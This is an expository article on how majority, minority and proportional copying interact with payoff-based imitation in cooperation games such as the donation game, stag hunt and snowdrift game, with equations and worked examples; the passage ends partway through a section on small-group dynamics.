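# Copying the majority, copying the minority and the evolution of cooperation

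## Cooperation games and learning by copying

In the study of evolution, cooperation is behaviour that benefits others at some disadvantage to whoever performs it. People acquire many of their habits, including helping and shirking, through social learning, which means learning by watching and dealing with others. In *Cognitive culture*, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues described the rules that humans and other animals may follow when they learn this way, including copying the majority, copying rare behaviour and copying the most successful individual. These rules matter for cooperation because they determine which habits spread. A group whose members copy the most successful individual can end up with quite different habits from one whose members copy the majority, even if both groups start out the same.

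Much of the theory goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, which treats the spread of habits much as biologists treat the spread of genes. Work on cooperation adds a game in which the habits people copy are strategies, and each strategy's payoff depends on what others do.

### The games

The simplest game of cooperation has two players and two choices. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. Hauert calls this game the prisoner's dilemma in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*. Others call it the donation game and use "prisoner's dilemma" for all games with the same ranking of payoffs.

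If b = 4 and c = 2, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, she loses 2 and the defector gains 4. Defecting saves the cost of 2 whatever the other player does, so each player does best to defect. But when both defect, they earn less than if both had cooperated. A game with this conflict is called a social dilemma.

The public goods game extends the conflict to larger groups. Each of N players either puts one unit into a common pool or keeps it. The game multiplies the pool by a synergy factor r and divides it equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing. A contributor gets back only r/N of her own unit. She therefore loses by contributing whenever r is below N, as Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, but the group gains whenever r is above 1. With four players and r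 = 2, everyone earns 1 if all contribute. If only three contribute, they earn 0.5 each and the fourth player earns 1.5.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives the hare a value of 3 whatever the other hunter does. A shared stag is worth 4 to each, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Unlike in the donation game, nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, but cooperating is still risky. A hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected value only if she thinks the chance that her partner will do the same is more than three-quarters. The stag hunt is the standard coordination game, in which each strategy does better relative to the alternative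 as more others play it.

The snowdrift game reverses this. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c. If both shovel, they split the cost; if one shovels, both still get home. Shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, but staying in the car while the other driver shovels is better still. Each strategy does better when it is rare, which makes this an anti-coordination game. Hauert suggests that the game may fit biology better than the prisoner's dilemma, for instance where bacteria make a costly enzyme that destroys penicillin and so protects their neighbours too.

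| Payoff to a player | Both cooperate | Only she cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 4, c = 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Snowdrift game (b = 4, c = 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

### Success copying

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become more common over time, whereas classical game theory studies what a reasoning player would choose. Players in the evolutionary theory need not reason. Each has a strategy, plays, receives a payoff, and occasionally copies another player's strategy. The theory began in biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" can also mean change in beliefs and norms, and that the theory's modest assumptions about rationality often suit social life better than the classical ones.

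Most models assume success copying, also called payoff-biased learning, in which people adopt the behaviour of those who earn more. In the version Hauert describes, a player compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen player. If the other player did better, she switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Otherwise, she keeps her own. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) uses a simpler version, in which imitators adopt the strategy of the highest earners.

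Success copying is fatal to cooperation in the donation game if the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let a fraction x of the population cooperate. Cooperators and defectors alike meet a cooperator with probability x, so both receive xb on average. Cooperators also pay c. They earn xb − c against the defectors' xb, and the gap between them is c however many cooperators there are. Whenever a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, then, only the cooperator has a reason to switch. Such mixed pairs come up in proportion to x(1 − x), and the share of cooperators changes at the rate

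dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, applied to the donation game. The rate is negative for every mix of cooperators and defectors, and the only stable outcome is x = 0. The rate does not depend on the benefit b, because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do, so making help more valuable does not slow the decline. With the payoffs above and 70% of the population cooperating, cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors 2.8. The population's average payoff, x(b − c), is then 1.4, and it falls towards zero as people copy their more successful neighbours.

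The same rule has milder effects in the other two-player games. In the stag hunt, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when they make up more than three-quarters of the population. Above that share everyone comes to hunt stag, and below it everyone comes to hunt hare, a pattern called bistability. Skyrms concludes from this that a population of hare hunters cannot get to stag hunting by these dynamics. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors settle into a stable mixture, with a cooperating share of 1 − c/(2b − c), or two-thirds for the payoffs in the table. Everyone then earns about 2.67, less than the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

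The donation game is therefore the hard case. If cooperation survives in it, something other than success copying in a well-mixed population must explain it. One possibility is that individuals interact on a network, where cooperators can cluster and help one another. Another is that they copy by a rule other than success.

### Copying by frequency

Success copying requires a learner to know what other people earn. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, observe that this is often hard to find out, especially for a newcomer, who may do better to copy the majority. It is usually easier to see how common a behaviour is than how well it has worked.

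Suppose a learner watches ten neighbours, her role models, and seven of them cooperate. If she is a proportional copier, she cooperates with probability 0.7, which she can do by copying one neighbour picked at random. A majority copier cooperates with a probability above 0.7, perhaps 0.8, and a minority copier with a probability below 0.7, perhaps 0.6. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, define majority copying, or conformity, as adopting the more common variant at a rate above its frequency, and minority copying, or anticonformity, as adopting it at a rate below its frequency. Under proportional copying, also called unbiased transmission, the rate equals the frequency.

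A minority copier can still side with the majority more often than not, as the one who cooperates with probability 0.6 does, but less often than a proportional copier would. None of the rules depends on payoffs or on which behaviour is being copied, so if seven of the ten neighbours defected, the same majority copier would defect with a probability above 0.7.

### What "conformity" means

Many papers call majority copying "conformity", but they also use the word for other things. Manfredi and colleagues find no unified framework for conformity, even among models of cooperation. Results about one kind of conformity may not hold for another.

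Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use "conformist" and "nonconformist" for players who choose the common or the rare strategy because it gives them a higher payoff. Coordinators and anti-coordinators are clearer names. A coordinator adopts a strategy once its share of the population reaches a threshold set by her own payoffs. An anti-coordinator adopts it only while its share is at or below her threshold. In the stag hunt with Skyrms's payoffs, the threshold is three-quarters. If seven of ten hunters go after the stag, a majority copier joins them with a probability above 0.7, while a coordinator is certain to hunt hare. In the snowdrift game in the table, the threshold is two-thirds, so an anti-coordinator shovels with the majority when she sees six of ten drivers shovelling, but not when she sees seven.

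The donation game separates following payoffs from copying the majority. Defecting always pays c more than cooperating, however many others cooperate, so a player who follows her own payoff always defects. A majority copier surrounded by cooperators will usually cooperate. Coordination games and majority copying are otherwise similar enough that Molleman and colleagues used a coordination game to represent majority copying in the first step of their analysis. Because it was unclear how much of majority copying this game reflected, they then built a second model in which people respond to frequencies directly. The two models gave largely the same results.

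"Conformity" can also mean conditional cooperation within a repeated game. Dong, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, describe a strategy by two numbers: how much a player cooperates in the first round, and how strongly she follows the other players' choices from the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move, has the highest value of both. In a repeated public goods game, the equivalent strategy is to contribute everything in the first round and then match the others' average contribution from the previous round. Such a player copies moves but keeps the same strategy for the whole game, and whether that strategy spreads depends on its payoff.

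Repeating a game can change what a strategy earns and turn one game into another. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. He compares players who always defect with players who cooperate until their partner defects. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each on average, and a defector who meets one of them earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector earns 4. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt. Dong and colleagues conclude that conformity in general promotes the evolution of cooperation, but their result depends on this kind of reciprocity, so it gives no reason to expect majority copying to do the same in a game that people play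 once.

Psychologists use the word "conformity" more broadly still. Since Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, they have studied how people go along with a majority, even one that behaves unexpectedly. In this tradition, people conform if they are more likely to do something the more others do it. Claidière, Bowler and colleagues (2014), in *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, divide conformity by strength. Suppose 80% of a community does A and the rest does B. A person shows hyper-conformity if their probability of doing A is above 0.8, linear conformity if it is exactly 0.8, and weak conformity if it is between 0.5 and 0.8.

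Hyper-conformity is majority copying, and linear conformity is proportional copying. Weak conformity is more confusing because Denton and colleagues' definition counts it as anticonformity. For example, a learner who cooperates with probability 0.6 when seven of ten neighbours cooperate is a weak conformist to Claidière and colleagues but an anticonformist to Denton and colleagues. Claidière and colleagues use "anti-conformity" only for people who become less likely to adopt a behaviour as it becomes more common. Experimental evidence of "conformity" in the broad sense may therefore be evidence of any of the three copying rules.

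Only hyper-conformity makes a group uniform by itself. Suppose 70% of a large group cooperate and every new member observes the whole group before choosing. If newcomers copy proportionally, 70% of them cooperate and the group stays as it was. If they are weak conformists, perhaps 60% cooperate and the majority shrinks. If they are hyper-conformists, perhaps 80% cooperate, and later newcomers see a larger majority and exaggerate it again, until nobody defects.

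Other forces can make up for a weaker response. In a small group of proportional copiers, chance eventually leads everyone to the same behaviour (fixation), and the probability that this behaviour is cooperation equals cooperation's starting share. A slight preference for one option also adds up over time. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* shows this with zoo visitors who could answer questions in words or drawings. They leaned towards writing and otherwise responded roughly in proportion to the mix on display. If each display were made up of the previous answers, the share of written answers would reach about 80%.

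### The question

When players in the donation game copy based on both success and frequency, each kind of copying influences the share of cooperators. Success copying always pushes this share down. Majority copying pushes it up when most people cooperate and down when most defect, so it can defend existing cooperation but works against the first few cooperators in a population of defectors. Minority copying helps cooperators while they are few and holds them back once they are many.

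Researchers disagree about how majority copying affects the evolution of cooperation. Molleman and colleagues conclude that it hinders cooperation, contrary to much earlier opinion, while Manfredi and colleagues report that it helps on regular networks and can do harm on networks where a few members have most of the links. *When groups attract* (2026) still treats the effect of different ways of imitating on collective behaviour as a fundamental question. For cooperation, the question is which copying rule sustains it, at what level, and from what starting share of cooperators.

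## How each copying rule changes what is common

A copying rule can make a population uniform or keep it mixed even if nobody gains or loses by what they do. The standard model of copying without payoffs comes from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book. Each person in the model shows one of two behaviours, such as cooperating or defecting, and each generation learns from the one before.

### Three role models

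Let p be the share of the population that cooperates. In the simplest version of the model, each learner observes three random members of the previous generation. If all three behave the same way, the learner copies them. If they split two to one, the learner adopts the more common behaviour with probability 2/3 + D/3 and the rarer one with probability 1/3 − D/3, where D is the conformity coefficient.

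When D is 0, the learner follows the two-thirds majority two-thirds of the time, which is proportional copying. A positive D means majority copying and a negative D means minority copying. D must lie between −2 and 1 because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. At −2 the learner always copies the odd one out, at −0.5 she is equally likely to copy the odd one out or the pair, and at 1 she always copies the pair.

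| Cooperators among the three role models | Share of learners who see this | Probability that they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

Multiplying the last two entries in each row and adding up the results gives p′, the share of cooperators in the next generation. The terms without D add up to p, because proportional copying leaves the share as it was. The terms with D are D·p²(1 − p) and −D·p(1 − p)². Together they give

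p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how many learners see a mixed sample, since the rule makes a difference only to them. The factor 2p − 1 is the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors. It is zero when the two are equally common, because as many learners then have two cooperating role models as have two defecting ones, and their biases cancel. Copying therefore changes the share of cooperators little when the population is evenly split or nearly uniform, and most when the majority is about 79%.

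Suppose that 60% of the population cooperates at the start. The equation then gives the following shares of cooperators.

| Generation | Majority copying (D = 0.5) | Proportional copying (D = 0) | Minority copying (D = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.600 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.600 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

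Majority copying changes the population slowly at first because 43% of learners in the first generation see two cooperators and 29% see only one, so their effects on cooperation partly cancel. As cooperators become more common, fewer learners see a majority of defectors, and the change speeds up until mixed samples become scarce. The equation is the same for both behaviours, so if 40% cooperate at the start, majority copying reduces cooperation to about 3% in ten generations.

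### Where the population settles

A fixed point is a share of cooperators that stays the same from one generation to the next. Under proportional copying, every share is a fixed point. Under majority copying and minority copying, the only fixed points are those where nobody, half the population or everybody cooperates. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

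When either behaviour is very rare, its share is multiplied by about 1 − D in each generation. Near an even split, the distance from one-half is multiplied by about 1 + D/2. With D = 0.5, a rare behaviour loses half its share in each generation, while a small departure from an even split grows by a quarter. All-cooperator and all-defector populations are therefore both stable, and whichever behaviour starts in the majority takes over. With D = −1, a rare behaviour doubles its share in each generation and a small departure from an even split halves, so the population settles at one-half from any mixed starting point.

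Minority copying protects a rare behaviour but cannot bring back one that has disappeared. If nobody cooperates, every learner sees three defectors and defects, however strongly she prefers the minority behaviour. When Denton and colleagues extended the model to more than two behaviours in 2022, they explicitly kept the condition that learners never acquire a behaviour absent from their sample.

The equation describes a population so large that chance plays no part. In such a population, a rare behaviour never quite disappears under minority copying, but in a small one it can. If one person in a population of 100 cooperates, and 100 learners each observe three of the 100 at random, the chance that no learner becomes a cooperator is 14% under minority copying with D = −1, 37% under proportional copying and 60% under majority copying with D = 0.5. Once cooperation has disappeared, none of the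 three rules can bring it back, and it returns only if someone starts cooperating without having seen it.

### More role models

Many later models kept Boyd and Richerson's simplest assumptions. Denton (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of conformity*, lists them: people observe a few role models and apply a single coefficient, the number of role models and the coefficient stay constant over time, and there are only two behaviours. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the outcome.

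Boyd and Richerson's general model allows any number of role models, n. A learner who sees j of them cooperate does so herself with probability

j/n + D(j)/n,

where D(j) can differ from one majority to another. With four role models there is still only one coefficient, for splits of three to one, and the equation for p′ stays the same. With five there are two, because a majority can be three to two or four to one. A learner may then respond to one majority quite differently from the other. Denton and colleagues suggest that a fashion might attract people when a slight majority has taken it up and put them off when almost everyone has.

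Fruit flies seem to do something similar. In an experiment that Denton and colleagues describe, females watched other females mate with males painted pink or green. When 60% of the females they watched had chosen one colour, the observers chose it more than 60% of the time, but when 83% had chosen it, the observers chose it less than 83% of the time. A single value of D cannot describe this behaviour, because D would have to be positive at 60% and negative at 83%.

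Five role models also allow a population to overshoot. Consider learners who always take the minority option in a mixed sample and follow their role models only when all five agree. They cooperate if they see one, two or five cooperators, so

p′ = 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³ + p⁵.

This is the limit of minority copying, with D(3) = −3 and D(4) = −4. An even split is still a fixed point but is no longer stable. If 60% of the population cooperates, about 60% of learners see three or four cooperators and another 1% see none. Both groups defect, which leaves 38.5% cooperating. In the next generation, most learners with mixed samples see a majority of defectors, so they cooperate. The share of cooperators goes from 0.60 to 0.385, 0.629, 0.360, 0.648 and 0.347, and eventually alternates between about 0.34 and 0.66.

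This happens because the slope of p′ at one-half is −1.25, so a small departure from an even split switches to the other side of one-half in the next generation and becomes a quarter larger. The swings stop growing because a larger majority produces more unanimous samples, in which the learner copies her role models.

The same extreme rule causes no cycle with three role models. Starting from 60%, the population moves to 50.4% in one generation and stays close to an even split. In an evenly split population, a quarter of samples of three are unanimous, compared with one in sixteen samples of five. Learners with three role models therefore carry over more of the existing mix, which dampens the response. With four role models, the population can overshoot one-half, but by less each time.

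Cycles of this kind require very strong minority copying. Suppose learners with five role models take the minority option with probability m whenever their sample is mixed. The slope at one-half is then 1 + (7 − 25m)/8, which falls below −1 only if m is above 0.92. The threshold is lower when each learner observes more people. With ten role models, and a coin toss to settle five-to-five splits, it is about 0.71. Populations of milder minority copiers of this type return to an even split after a small disturbance, as in Boyd and Richerson's simplest model.

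Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020) worked out the behaviour of the general model in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity*. Strong minority copying can produce stable cycles with as few as five role models and chaos with as few as ten. In a chaotic population, the share of cooperators neither settles down nor repeats itself, and two populations that start out almost alike soon follow different paths. This can happen without any outside change, so a rise or fall in cooperation from one generation to the next does not prove that the costs or benefits of cooperating have changed.

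The 2020 paper also found new fixed points when people copy the majority at some frequencies and the minority at others. *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2021) gives an example with five role models, D(3) = 1.9 and D(4) = −0.7. A learner who sees three cooperators then cooperates with probability 0.98, but one who sees four cooperates with probability only 0.66. Because slight majorities grow and large ones shrink, the share of cooperators settles at about 81% if it starts above half and about 19% if it starts below half. A large majority of cooperators can thus coexist with a lasting minority of defectors without any difference in payoffs.

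The number of role models matters less in populations where everyone copies the majority. As long as learners are disproportionately likely to copy any majority they see, the behaviour that starts out more common takes over, whether they observe three people or thirty. Contrary to earlier belief, the 2020 results show that minority copying does not always lead to an even split, and that a population does not have to end up either uniform or evenly divided. Denton and colleagues also found that majority copying does not always preserve differences between groups that exchange migrants, and they studied when a new copying tendency can spread.

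### A bias that changes over time

The strength and direction of a copying bias may differ between generations. In experiments on judging numbers of dots, young children copied the minority while older ones copied the majority. Patterns in American baby names from 1960 to 2010 look like the result of minority copying, whereas boys' names from 1880 to 1930 look more like the result of majority copying or a shared liking for particular names. Denton, Liberman and Feldman therefore let the conformity coefficient take a new random value in each generation, the same for all learners.

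With three role models, and as long as the values of the coefficient D always come from the same distribution, the population still ends up with no cooperators, half cooperators or only cooperators. But the average value of D no longer determines which of these outcomes the population can reach. If D were constant at zero, a population with 60% cooperators would stay at 60%. If D instead varies around an average of zero, the same population has an 80% chance of ending evenly split and a 20% chance of ending with everyone cooperating.

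These odds arise because an average D of zero keeps the expected share of cooperators at 0.6, and with three role models a majority never turns into a minority. The share must therefore end at one-half or 1, and the average is 0.6 only if one-half is four times as likely. If 40% had cooperated at the start, the population would have had an 80% chance of ending evenly split and a 20% chance of losing cooperation altogether.

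When the coefficient D varies between generations, an even split and both uniform states can all be stable at the same time, which is impossible when D is constant. In one of the paper's examples, D is 0.99 in two-thirds of generations and −1.5 in the rest, so learners copy the majority on average. Near an even split, a generation of majority copying multiplies a small departure from one-half by 1.495, and a generation of minority copying multiplies it by 0.25. Two generations of majority copying and one of minority copying therefore shrink the departure to 56% of its original size, which makes the even split stable. It would be unstable if D were constant at its average of 0.16. The uniform states are also stable, because the rare behaviour's share falls to a hundredth of its previous value in most generations and increases only 2.5-fold in the others.

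Stability depends on how the factors multiply over time. One strong reversal can undo several generations of change in the other direction, so the average of the coefficients is a poor guide to their combined effect. For the same reason, two groups with the same average bias can end up different, one evenly split and the other uniform. Denton and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to infer copying biases from differences between real populations.

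Some of the older results still hold. If learners copy the majority on average for every majority they might see, the population converges to one of the three familiar outcomes with any number of role models, even if that number also varies at random. If learners copy the minority on average and have more than four role models, the population may never settle. Selection can narrow the outcomes further. With three role models and an average D of zero, a weak average advantage for one behaviour rules out the even split, so the population eventually becomes uniform.

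### More than two behaviours

People often have choices besides cooperating and defecting, such as staying out of the joint project altogether. The 2022 paper by Denton and colleagues shows that treating such cases as a choice between cooperating and not cooperating can give the wrong answer.

Suppose 40% of people cooperate, 35% defect and 25% stay out, and learners copy the majority. In a model with two options, cooperators are a minority of 40% against 60%, and they die out. In a model with three, cooperating is the most common single behaviour, and it takes over. With three role models, the share of behaviour i changes according to

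pᵢ′ = pᵢ + D·pᵢ(pᵢ − S),

where S is the sum of the squared shares of all the behaviours. In the example S is 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345. Under majority copying, every behaviour whose share is above S becomes more common. At first this includes defecting, at 0.35, as well as cooperating. But S rises as cooperation spreads, and eventually it overtakes the share of defectors, who then decline.

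A behaviour therefore wins if it is more common than each of its rivals, even without an absolute majority. Denton and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of role models if learners always copy the majority. If two behaviours tie for first place, each ends up with half of the population and the rest disappear. Chance would almost always break an exact tie in a real population, so this exception matters little in practice.

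Under mild minority copying, all the behaviours present become equally common. Cooperators would settle at a third of the population if there were three options and at a tenth if there were ten. Denton and colleagues make the same point with the example of a new fertiliser introduced where farmers already use two others. If the farmers are minority copiers, a third of them should adopt it, but a model that distinguishes only between users and non-users predicts that half will. How far minority copying supports cooperation therefore depends on how many alternatives people see as distinct.

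Learners who copy the majority in some samples and the minority in others can produce outcomes that neither tendency produces alone. In an example with four role models and three behaviours, learners lean towards the minority when their sample splits three to one, adopting the more common behaviour with probability 0.675. When the sample splits two, one and one, they lean towards the behaviour they see twice, adopting it with probability 0.725. The population then loses one behaviour and divides evenly between the other two, even if all three shares differ at the start. Once only two behaviours are common, most learners who see the third see it in a two-one-one sample, where their bias works against it. Learners see the two common behaviours together mainly in three-to-one samples, where the lean towards the minority keeps the two shares equal.

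Cycles and chaos can also occur with three behaviours. With five role models the population seems always to settle, unlike with two behaviours. With fifteen, very strong minority copying made one behaviour alternate between 26% and 41% of the population, while another rose as the first fell and the last stayed at about a third. Even stronger minority copying led to chaos. As with two behaviours, the bias has to be extreme. The coefficient in the cycling example was −5.9, close to its lower limit of −6.

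### Graded behaviours

Cooperation is often a matter of degree. When members of a group can put any part of their money into a common pool, two of them are unlikely to choose exactly the same amount, so it is unclear what the majority is. Earlier models avoided this problem by defining majority copying as a preference for the average. In *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordered traits*, Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2025) instead measure a value's popularity by how close it is to other people's values.

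The two definitions can differ a good deal. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, gives the example of a population in which 60% of people share everything they have and 40% share nothing. A learner who copies the average shares 60% of what she has, which nobody else does. A majority copier in Boyd and Richerson's sense shares everything with a probability above 0.6 and otherwise shares nothing.

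Heinrich Mora and colleagues measure a value's popularity by adding up its distances from its k nearest neighbours in the learner's sample. They call this sum the value's k-dispersal, and a low k-dispersal means the value is popular. Suppose a learner sees six people contribute 10%, 15%, 25%, 60%, 70% and 90% of their money, and k is 2. The nearest neighbours of 15% are 10% and 25%, at distances of 5 and 10 points, so its k-dispersal is 15. The k-dispersal of 90% is 20 + 30 = 50. The average over all six is 30.

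A majority copier is more likely than a proportional copier to pick a value with a below-average dispersal, and less likely to pick one with an above-average dispersal. With a conformity coefficient of 0.9, she picks 15% with probability 0.23 and 90% with probability 0.08, whereas a proportional copier picks each with probability 0.17. The average contribution is 45%, 15 points from the nearest contribution anyone made. After picking a value, the learner draws her own contribution from a normal distribution centred on it and cut off at 0 and 100%. The distribution's standard deviation, σ, measures how imprecisely people copy.

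Heinrich Mora and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 people who started with values spread evenly over the whole range. Each learner observed five role models. After 100 generations they calculated an index of polarization, which is 0 if everyone has the same value and 1 if everyone is at one of the two extremes, with some at each. An even spread gives about 0.33.

| Copying rule | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 |
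|---|---|---|---|
| Majority copying (coefficient 0.8) | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.217 |
| Proportional copying | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.284 |
| Minority copying (coefficient −0.8) | 0.538 | 0.411 | 0.316 |
| Avoiding all role models | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.350 |

Majority copying produced near-agreement when learners were precise. When they were imprecise, it left wide differences between people, and some populations gathered well away from the middle. Heinrich Mora and colleagues conclude that majority copying need not make a population uniform. That result depends heavily on copying errors, which keep creating new variation for the bias to remove. The Santa Fe Institute likewise says in *New study offers insights into how populations conform* (2025) that populations rarely converge on a single trait unless people copy perfectly, which it calls an unrealistic assumption. In some simulations with only 21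 possible values, nearly everyone ended up with the same value, because a learner who rounds to the nearest step can correct a small error. Majority copying may therefore produce a more exact norm where people give whole coins than where they can give any amount.

Minority copying had a different effect when behaviour varied along a range than it has when there are only two behaviours. With precise learners, values piled up at both ends of the range and became scarce in the middle. In a public goods game, many people would give nearly everything and many would give nearly nothing. The ends of the range seem to contribute to this. A learner who copies someone close to zero cannot go below it, so her errors keep her near the edge more often than near any other point. When Heinrich Mora and colleagues joined the two ends into a circle, like the hours on a clock, the build-up disappeared.

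It also disappeared when learners avoided every role model instead of copying the unpopular ones (last row of the table). Unlike majority and minority copiers, these learners prefer values far from those of everyone they observe. In a population where everyone gives nothing, minority copiers have nobody more generous to copy and can raise contributions only through copying errors, while these learners would start giving even without such errors.

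*Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) compared a model in which people favour clusters of common values with models in which they favour the average. The cluster model fitted data on human decisions better under many conditions, and in simulations it often moved populations towards the ends of a spectrum faster. In a group divided between generous and stingy members, averaging would move people towards moderate contributions. If members copy clusters instead, the group may move towards one of the two camps, and the outcome then depends heavily on which camp is larger at the start.

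## Adding majority or minority copying to success copying in a social dilemma

Success copying reduces cooperation in the donation game whatever the share of cooperators. Majority and minority copying can raise or lower it. To find the net effect when people combine success copying with either of these, one has to express both effects in the same units. Molleman and colleagues did this by treating majority copying as if it were success copying in a second game, where a strategy earns more when more people use it.

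### Frequency copying as a second game

In the second game, two players earn s each if they make the same choice and nothing if they differ. When a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators earn ps on average and defectors earn (1 − p)s. Cooperators therefore earn s(2p − 1) more than defectors, which is positive when cooperators are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority. Someone who copies success in this game favours the more common strategy, as a majority copier does. The payoff s is hypothetical and measures how strongly common behaviour attracts people, on the same scale as the real payoffs.

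Let g be the share of learning that follows frequency, so that 1 − g is the share that follows success. Everyone uses the same mixture. In the donation game cooperators always earn c less than defectors. Weighting the two differences by how often people act on them gives the net push towards cooperation:

net push = −(1 − g)c + g·s(2p − 1).

The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × net push.

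Molleman and colleagues considered only majority copying, for which s is positive. A negative s makes the second game reward rarity, which represents minority copying. When s = 0, the second term disappears, leaving proportional copying.

If all learning follows frequency, the rate of change is s·p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Boyd and Richerson's model with three or four role models has the same expression for the change per generation, with the conformity coefficient D in place of s. The second game therefore represents their simplest kind of copying well, provided that s is the right size.

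### The three rules in the donation game

Suppose that cooperating costs c = 0.1, s is 0.2 for majority copying and −0.2 for minority copying, and half of all learning follows frequency (g = 0.5). The net push is then −0.05 + 0.1(2p − 1) under majority copying, −0.05 − 0.1(2p − 1) under minority copying and −0.05 under proportional copying.

| Share of cooperators | Success copying only | With majority copying | With proportional copying | With minority copying |
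|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 25% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 75% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

With majority copying, everyone comes to cooperate if more than 75% cooperate at the start, because the pull of the majority outweighs the cost of cooperating, but cooperation disappears if fewer do. Starting from 70%, cooperation declines slowly at first, because the push is only −0.01, and then faster as the majority shrinks and defectors become the majority. Below 25%, cooperators do worse than they would if people copied success alone.

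Minority copying leads to 25% cooperators from any mixed start. Below 25%, more people switch to cooperation because it is rare than abandon it because of its low payoffs. Above 25%, cooperation declines, and above one-half both success copying and minority copying reduce it. Since only a quarter of its members cooperate, the population earns a quarter of what it would earn if everyone did.

Proportional copying only slows the decline in cooperation. The share of cooperators falls from 90% to 10% in 44 units of time under success copying alone, and in 88 when half of learning is proportional copying.

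### When cooperation can survive

Setting the net push to zero gives the share of cooperators at which the two forces balance. For majority copying, it is

p* = 1/2 + (1 − g)c/(2gs).

The population moves away from this share, up if it starts above and down if it starts below. Full cooperation is stable if p* is less than 1, which requires gs > (1 − g)c, or

g > c/(c + s).

With c = 0.1 and s = 0.2, cooperation can take over only if more than a third of learning follows frequency (g > 1/3). At g = 0.4, it takes over only if more than 87.5% of people cooperate at the start, and this threshold drops to 53% at g = 0.9. The threshold stays above one-half as long as people give any weight to success. Universal defection is stable for every value of g, because the success and frequency terms are both negative when nearly everyone defects.

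For minority copying, let s stand for the strength without its minus sign. The balance is then at

p* = 1/2 − (1 − g)c/(2gs),

and the population moves towards it. This share is positive under exactly the same condition, g > c/(c + s), and if the condition fails, cooperators die out. The two balance points are mirror images: at g = 0.4 minority copying holds cooperators at 12.5%, and at g = 0.9 at 47%. It cannot hold them at one-half or above. At an even split neither behaviour is rarer, so minority copying has no effect and the cost of cooperating decides the direction. Above an even split, minority copying favours defectors too.

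In many social dilemmas, the advantage of defecting depends on how many others cooperate. Whether full cooperation is stable then depends on the advantage of a lone defector among cooperators. In Molleman and colleagues' example, two cooperators earn 0.6 each, two defectors earn 0.2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 while the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns 0.2 more than cooperating against a defector and 0.4 more against a cooperator. With s = 0.2, majority copying can protect full cooperation only if it makes up more than two-thirds of learning. If it makes up 80% (g = 0.8), it leads to full cooperation only if more than 71% of the population cooperates at the start.

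### Groups of 30

These calculations assume a population so large that chance plays no part. Molleman and colleagues' other model, in which people respond to frequencies directly, follows small groups instead. It uses a process that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, call pairwise comparison. At each step, two members of the group meet at random and one of them may copy the other. If they already behave alike, nothing changes. If they differ, the learner switches with a probability of

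1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) when she follows success, and
1/(1 + e^(−δF)) when she follows frequency.

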